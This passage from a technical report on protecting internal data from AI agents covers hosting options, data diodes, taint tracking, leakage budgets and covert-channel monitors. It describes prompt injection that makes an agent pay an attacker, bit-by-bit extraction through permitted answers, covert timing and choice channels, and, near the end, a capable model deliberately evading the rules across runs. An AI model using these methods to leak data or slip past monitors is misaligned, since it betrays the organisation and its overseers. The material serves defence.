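An agent also sends internal data out if its model runs on a provider's servers, because each step of the agent loop sends the whole context there. If the agent reads the sales table at step 2 of a 20-step run, the provider receives the table 18 times, once for each later step, even if the agent never uses the web. Read literally, the five-rule policy's contact rule would forbid such a model, because the agent contacts an outside server at every step it takes in the internal zone.

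The company must therefore either assume the provider can read everything sent to the model or keep the data from reaching the provider. The company has three main options.

| Option | What the provider receives | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the company's own machines | Nothing | The company's own security and hardware |
| Use a hosted model under contract | The whole context at every step | The provider keeping its promises and its systems secure |
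| Send requests through a filtering gateway | The context without the items the gateway removes | The gateway recognising what is sensitive |

**Local hosting** gives the clearest boundary. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. It first tried commercial hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own infrastructure, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company. Hugging Face is an AI company that already had suitable hardware and staff, whereas the pump maker would have to buy or rent the hardware and hire the staff. It could also choose only among models whose weights it can obtain. Local hosting does not restrict the agent's web searches, so the agent would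 still need every other control.

**A contract** can forbid the provider to train on the company's data, limit how long it keeps prompts, and specify the countries where it processes them. Japan's rules for municipalities rely partly on such terms. These terms govern what the provider does with data it has already received, and the customer usually can't check compliance directly. Relying on them is reasonable for much office work, since companies already trust outside firms with their email and accounts. For the pump maker, it means adding the provider to the list of permitted readers for the sales database, and the sales director should make that decision, not the analyst.

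Claude Code can send its model requests through **a filtering gateway**, which reads and changes them before passing them on to the provider. The gateway could replace "Eastmere Water" with "Customer 17" and put the name back when the reply arrives. This works for names and account numbers, which the model rarely needs. It doesn't work for the sales figures, because the model needs them to explain a 31% drop. A customer's size, region and order history may also identify it without a name.

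The company could also run the planner in FIDES on a provider's servers and the quarantined model locally. A stronger model could then do the planning, and the sales figures would reach the provider only if the planner opened the variable that held them.

Whichever option it chooses, a company that uses a hosted model should restrict which of the provider's services the agent can reach. Many providers offer web search, code execution and file storage alongside the model. The provider runs these searches from its own network, so they never pass through the company's proxy. By default, SplitBench's relay forwards only requests for model output, which blocks those services. The pump maker should do the same and use its own search tool.

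### One-way links and transfer guards

Some organisations, such as defence ministries and power plants, use one-way links, also called data diodes, so that the boundary doesn't depend on software that someone could misconfigure. A typical diode has a light source on one side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other. No command or stolen password can make data flow back, because the hardware for it is missing.

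A diode that points inward enforces Denning's rule in hardware by letting public data in and keeping internal data from leaving. It also rules out most of what people want from an agent with web access. Loading a page requires sending a request, so an agent behind the diode can't search, follow a link or log in to a website. It can't use a hosted model either, because its prompts can't reach the provider. File transfer also needs adapting. The receiver can't confirm that a file arrived, so the sender often transmits everything more than once.

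The pump maker could still produce a briefing this way. A program outside the network would collect trade news every night and send it in through the diode, and an agent running on a local model would search the stored copy. The agent could read the sales figures first and then run any search, including one for Eastmere, because its queries would never leave the building. But it would find only what the nightly program had collected. Hidden instructions in the news would also cross the diode, so the agent would still need integrity rules.

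Data that has to leave the internal network can go through a transfer guard, which checks each message against fixed rules and passes on only what conforms, sometimes after a person has approved it. The safest guards accept only a few rigid formats and build a new message from the checked values, so any extra data hidden in the original is left behind. Japanese municipalities use a related method, file cleaning, on incoming material.

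For the briefing, the guard might accept one code for a product line and one for a country, provided the company had authorised that disclosure. A separate outside agent, with no access to internal data, would research the topic and send its findings in through the diode. The inside agent could not write its own search terms, attach a file or exchange messages with a website. A hostile page that took control of the inside agent could influence only which of the 48 permitted messages the agent sent, and when.

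## What can still leak when every rule is obeyed?

If the labels are right and every call passes through the checker, no text marked internal reaches an outside website unless someone has released it. But an agent's choice of actions also reveals information, and a system that lets the agent act outside the network after reading internal data may not prevent this kind of leak.

### What taint tracking guarantees

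Costa and colleagues show that their labelled agent loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. A run has this property if repeating the calls the agent made, with different internal data but the same public data, leaves everything outsiders can see unchanged.

In symbols, let *g* be the combined effect of one run's calls on the stored data. For any two states of the data *d*₁ and *d*₂ with the same public part, explicit secrecy requires that

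public part of *g*(*d*₁) = public part of *g*(*d*₂).

The test keeps the sequence of calls fixed, so it doesn't detect what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls. The model also excludes timing and the length of network messages.

The formula is looser than the label check. It also keeps fixed the words the model has written into each call. A search containing "Eastmere" would satisfy the formula, since the replay sends the same words whatever the database now holds. The label check stops that search because the words inherit the context's internal label, so the pump maker's protection comes from the label rules rather than the formal property.

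### One bit from two harmless pages

Suppose the agent's plan for the briefing is to open a public page about water budgets if orders from water utilities fell, and one about mining investment if they didn't. Both addresses were in the plan before the agent read any sales data.

| What the database shows | Page the agent opens | What an observer who knows the plan learns |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from water utilities fell | Water budgets | They fell |
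| Orders from water utilities did not fall | Mining investment | They did not fall |

Neither address contains a sales figure, so a checker that tracks only copied data allows both. The observer still learns one bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The cautious rule, which gives each call the label of the whole context, would refuse both.

An observer who runs neither website, such as an internet provider, can infer what a user asked from which servers the agent contacts and when, without reading the traffic. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) used this information to recover over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, by their own measure of similarity. Research agents visit 70 to 140 domains, which makes their traffic distinctive. Running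 the agent on the company's own machines does not prevent this. The tests tried to recover users' prompts, not the contents of a database, but a research topic chosen from sales figures would show up in the same traffic.

### The dispute over the agent's choices

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) bases its agent on a small programming language that tracks information through the agent's choices as well as its data. The language has instructions for sending text to a model, receiving its reply and starting a separate conversation. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. When a program branches on a secret, whatever it does inside the branch takes on the secret's label. If a secret would decide whether something is added to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the run.

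CaMeL, the design in which a planning model writes a complete program, has no such stop, so a skipped branch can reveal one bit of a secret, as in Fenton's example, and a loop can reveal the rest. Garby and colleagues found another gap in how CaMeL handles failed plans. The planning model receives an error message and tries again, but the code that manages retries runs outside the interpreter that checks labels. Each attempt therefore starts with clean labels, even though the error may have depended on private data. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this and censor the error messages, but without a formal guarantee. The agent built by Garby and colleagues instead practises on made-up data and writes its final program before it touches the real data.

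They object that FIDES relies on explicit secrecy, which by design ignores leaks through a program's choices. They consider explicit secrecy weakest where data can become code, because a program can then leak efficiently through those choices. The proof for FIDES also assumes that a model always gives the same reply to the same input, but real models' replies vary.

The theorem for the LLMbda calculus allows for this variation. Take two sets of inputs that differ only in their internal data. If the program always finishes, every public result has exactly the same probability in both cases. If some runs stall or the interpreter stops them, the probabilities may differ, but only within a limit:

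Δ ≤ (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2.

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that the run fails to finish in each case, and Δ is half the sum of the differences in probability over all public results. If 2% of runs fail to finish after a good quarter and 10% after a bad one, Δ is at most 6%. The proof holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

The theorem has limits that matter for a dual-zone network. It treats all data sources as part of the program, so it doesn't model real outside services. It compares the results of runs but not how long they took. A stopped run can reveal one bit of information, and an attacker who can start many runs may collect one bit from each. Endorsing untrusted data leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact, but releasing confidential data does not, so the guarantee would not cover the pump maker's decision to release a search topic.

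Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy, the weaker property, as a practical compromise. They argue that full noninterference would essentially forbid any call that may write somewhere public after any call that may read a secret. This is the two-state rule, which blocks the briefing. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a data tracker for Android phones, also use explicit secrecy.

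The two groups disagree mainly about how much harm the remaining leak can do. An agent that makes a few choices per task reveals a few bits, but one that writes its own programs can repeat the same small leak in a loop to send out an entire record. The criticism is therefore more serious for agents that write their own programs.

### Small releases add up

The usual way to permit some dependence is to release short answers in a fixed form. One yes-or-no answer discloses at most one bit, but *k* of them have 2ᵏ possible patterns and can disclose up to *k* bits. If the answers have *n*₁ to *n*ₖ options, the limit is

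log₂ *n*₁ + log₂ *n*₂ + … + log₂ *n*ₖ bits.

Suppose Eastmere's orders fell by some whole percentage between 0 and 100. An agent could ask whether the drop was over 50%, then whether it was over 25%, and keep halving the range. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find the exact figure, 31%, because 2⁷ = 128 is more than the 101 possibilities. Each answer would stay within a one-bit limit. The company therefore needs a limit on the total for each run and across runs, since an analyst could ask four of the questions on Monday and three on Tuesday.

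The field of quantitative information flow measures such leaks by the average reduction in an observer's uncertainty about the secret. The number of possible answers sets only an upper limit, which is one bit for a yes-or-no question. If orders fall in one quarter out of ten, a truthful answer to "did orders fall?" discloses 0.47 bits on average. The number of bits also doesn't measure harm. Whether the company is about to be sold is at most one bit, but it may be worth more to a competitor than the entire customer list.

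FIDES labels each answer with its form, such as yes-or-no, but does not track how much information several answers carry together. When it combines two labels, it keeps the form that can carry more information, so ten yes-or-no answers get the same label as one. Garby and colleagues calculate the log₂ *n* limit for a single endorsement and leave any limit on the total to whoever writes the policy.

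*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller ledger, designed at Amazon but not yet implemented. For each kind of confidential data, it would count the bytes the agent has read and the bytes it has sent out since. The agent cannot have leaked more than the smaller of the two totals. For example, an agent that reads 64 secret bytes and then sends two 50-byte requests has leaked at most 64 bytes, however it encoded them.

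For the briefing, this limit would be very loose. If the agent read a 40,000-byte sales table and sent 30 searches of 60 bytes each, the ledger's limit on the leak would be 1,800 bytes, or 14,400 bits. Eisenach and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent with web access and no secrets should write a menu of topics, and an agent with secrets and no web access should choose from it. Thirty choices from a menu of 48 topics disclose at most about 168 bits. This works only if nothing in the menu is derived from the secrets.

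*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a working ledger, though for a document assistant rather than an agent with tools. A small model on the user's machine reads a private document and writes the answer together with a larger cloud model. The cloud model sees only a version the user has approved, such as the question alone, and the answer as it is written. For each piece of the answer, the ledger adds an amount based on how far the private document changed that piece's probabilities. Once the total reaches a set limit, the document no longer influences the answer.

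The budget is in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. With 4 nats, the cloud's chance of guessing a random six-digit code in the document is at most 34%, compared with one in a million for a blind guess. This guarantee is weak because the budget limits only the average leak, so an occasional answer could still give away the whole code. To guarantee a chance of at most one in a thousand, the budget would have to be 0.006 nats. In practice, the code never appeared in an answer in 48 attempts with a budget of 4 nats and 48 with 16 nats.

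Small budgets also removed most of the benefit. Yuan and colleagues hid the numbers in school maths problems from the cloud model. Together, the cloud model and the user's machine solved 77% of the problems with no limit, using an average of 72 nats per answer, but only about 1% with a limit of 16 nats. When the cloud model instead wrote a program that the user's machine ran on the real numbers, they solved 69% and disclosed nothing extra. A company should look for an arrangement like that before setting budgets. Yuan and colleagues also point out that *n* answers about one document can disclose *n* times the budget, so the ledger should keep a running total for each document rather than restart with each question.

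*MNC* describes a system that picks the least risky form of a disclosure and keeps a running budget for agents that exchange messages. Each disclosure reduces the remaining budget by the amount it raises an estimated risk. The estimate comes from a calibrated model, so the budget is not a proven limit on the number of bits disclosed. None of these systems yet gives a working tool-using agent a proven limit on everything it discloses in a run.

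### Signals outside the message

In 1973, Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from passing on confidential data it has been given. Blocking the obvious outputs is not enough, because the program can also signal through covert channels, which are routes that nobody designed for communication. An agent's messages can carry hidden information in their wording, timing, length, number and order.

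Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, accepts that some leak always remains, since an agent can convey a bit by choosing whether to send a message. The practical aim is to make these channels too slow to be useful. A monitor can rewrite outgoing text in a standard form, which destroys many hidden patterns. Random delays make timing signals less reliable, but only a constant sending rate removes them completely.

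Metere's monitor also keeps a ledger of how much data may leak to each destination, and this allowance refills over time. This limits the rate of leakage but not the total, so a program could keep leaking data for months. In tests of fifteen ways of hiding data, the monitor completely stopped fourteen and limited the other. Metere wrote all fifteen encoders and works for Enclawed, a company that may have a commercial interest in the result. A program might also use a method that the tests didn't cover.

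The pump maker can avoid these channels altogether by having a separate program send its fixed list of 48 searches at the same hour every quarter.

### Wrong labels, missing rules and broad releases

Ordinary mistakes can leak far more than these channels. A 40,000-byte sales table contains up to 320,000 bits. At 5.6 bits per choice of topic, sending it out would take more than 57,000 searches. If somebody has mistakenly labelled the table public, an agent can send all of it in one call.

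Labels can be wrong even when software assigns them. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted after a detector finds no prompt injection in it. Any attack the detector misses then carries a trusted label, and the checker will correctly apply the policy for trusted data to a document that contains an attack.

When a rule is missing, it is often because nobody listed the channel it should cover. For example, some services speed up a large model by letting a smaller one guess the next words. Yuan and colleagues tested such a pair in which only the small local model had read a private document containing a secret six-digit code. In 5 of 48 sessions, all six digits reached the cloud in guesses that the large model rejected. The code never appeared in an answer, so checking only the answers would have missed these leaks.

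The two attacks that succeeded against the agent built by Garby and colleagues both exploited a broad exception. In each, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent had endorsed the contents in advance in its plan, as the task required, so it paid the attacker without breaking a rule. Removing the agent's power to endorse blocks this attack, but with one model it also lowered task completion from 75% to 62.5%. An account number can be almost anything, so the log₂ *n* limit for fixed lists gives no protection here. Releasing free-text search terms at the pump maker would have the same weakness.

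### Which leaks matter for which threat

How much each remaining leak matters depends on whether anybody is trying to use it.

| What remains | Injected instruction | Mistaken model | Model or user evading the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label or missing rule | High | High | High |
| Release that is too broad | High | Medium | High |
| Choice of which call to make | Medium | Low | High if repeated |
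| Timing, length and silence | Low | Low | Medium, and the main route left once the others are closed |

To defend against **an injected instruction**, the company should first correct its labels and narrow its releases, because an attacker will prefer a route that delivers the customer list in one call. Signalling through the choice of pages is slower and works only if the attacker can see which pages the agent opens, for example by owning some of them. Writing the plan before the agent reads any web text makes this signalling much harder to set up.

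A model that leaks by mistake does not disguise the data, so correct labels stop it from leaking names and figures. Its choices during normal work still reveal a little, but only to someone who is watching and knows how to interpret them. If this were the only threat, an elaborate defence against covert channels would not be worth the effort.

Different defenses matter most against **a deliberate evader**. A capable model, or the departing analyst, can encode information in permitted choices and spread it over many runs, so a limit on each answer does little. The company would need a limit on the total that follows the data across runs, or a ban on all outside contact after an internal read. Even then, the evader could signal by choosing when to start the next web session, unless the company also fixes the schedule.
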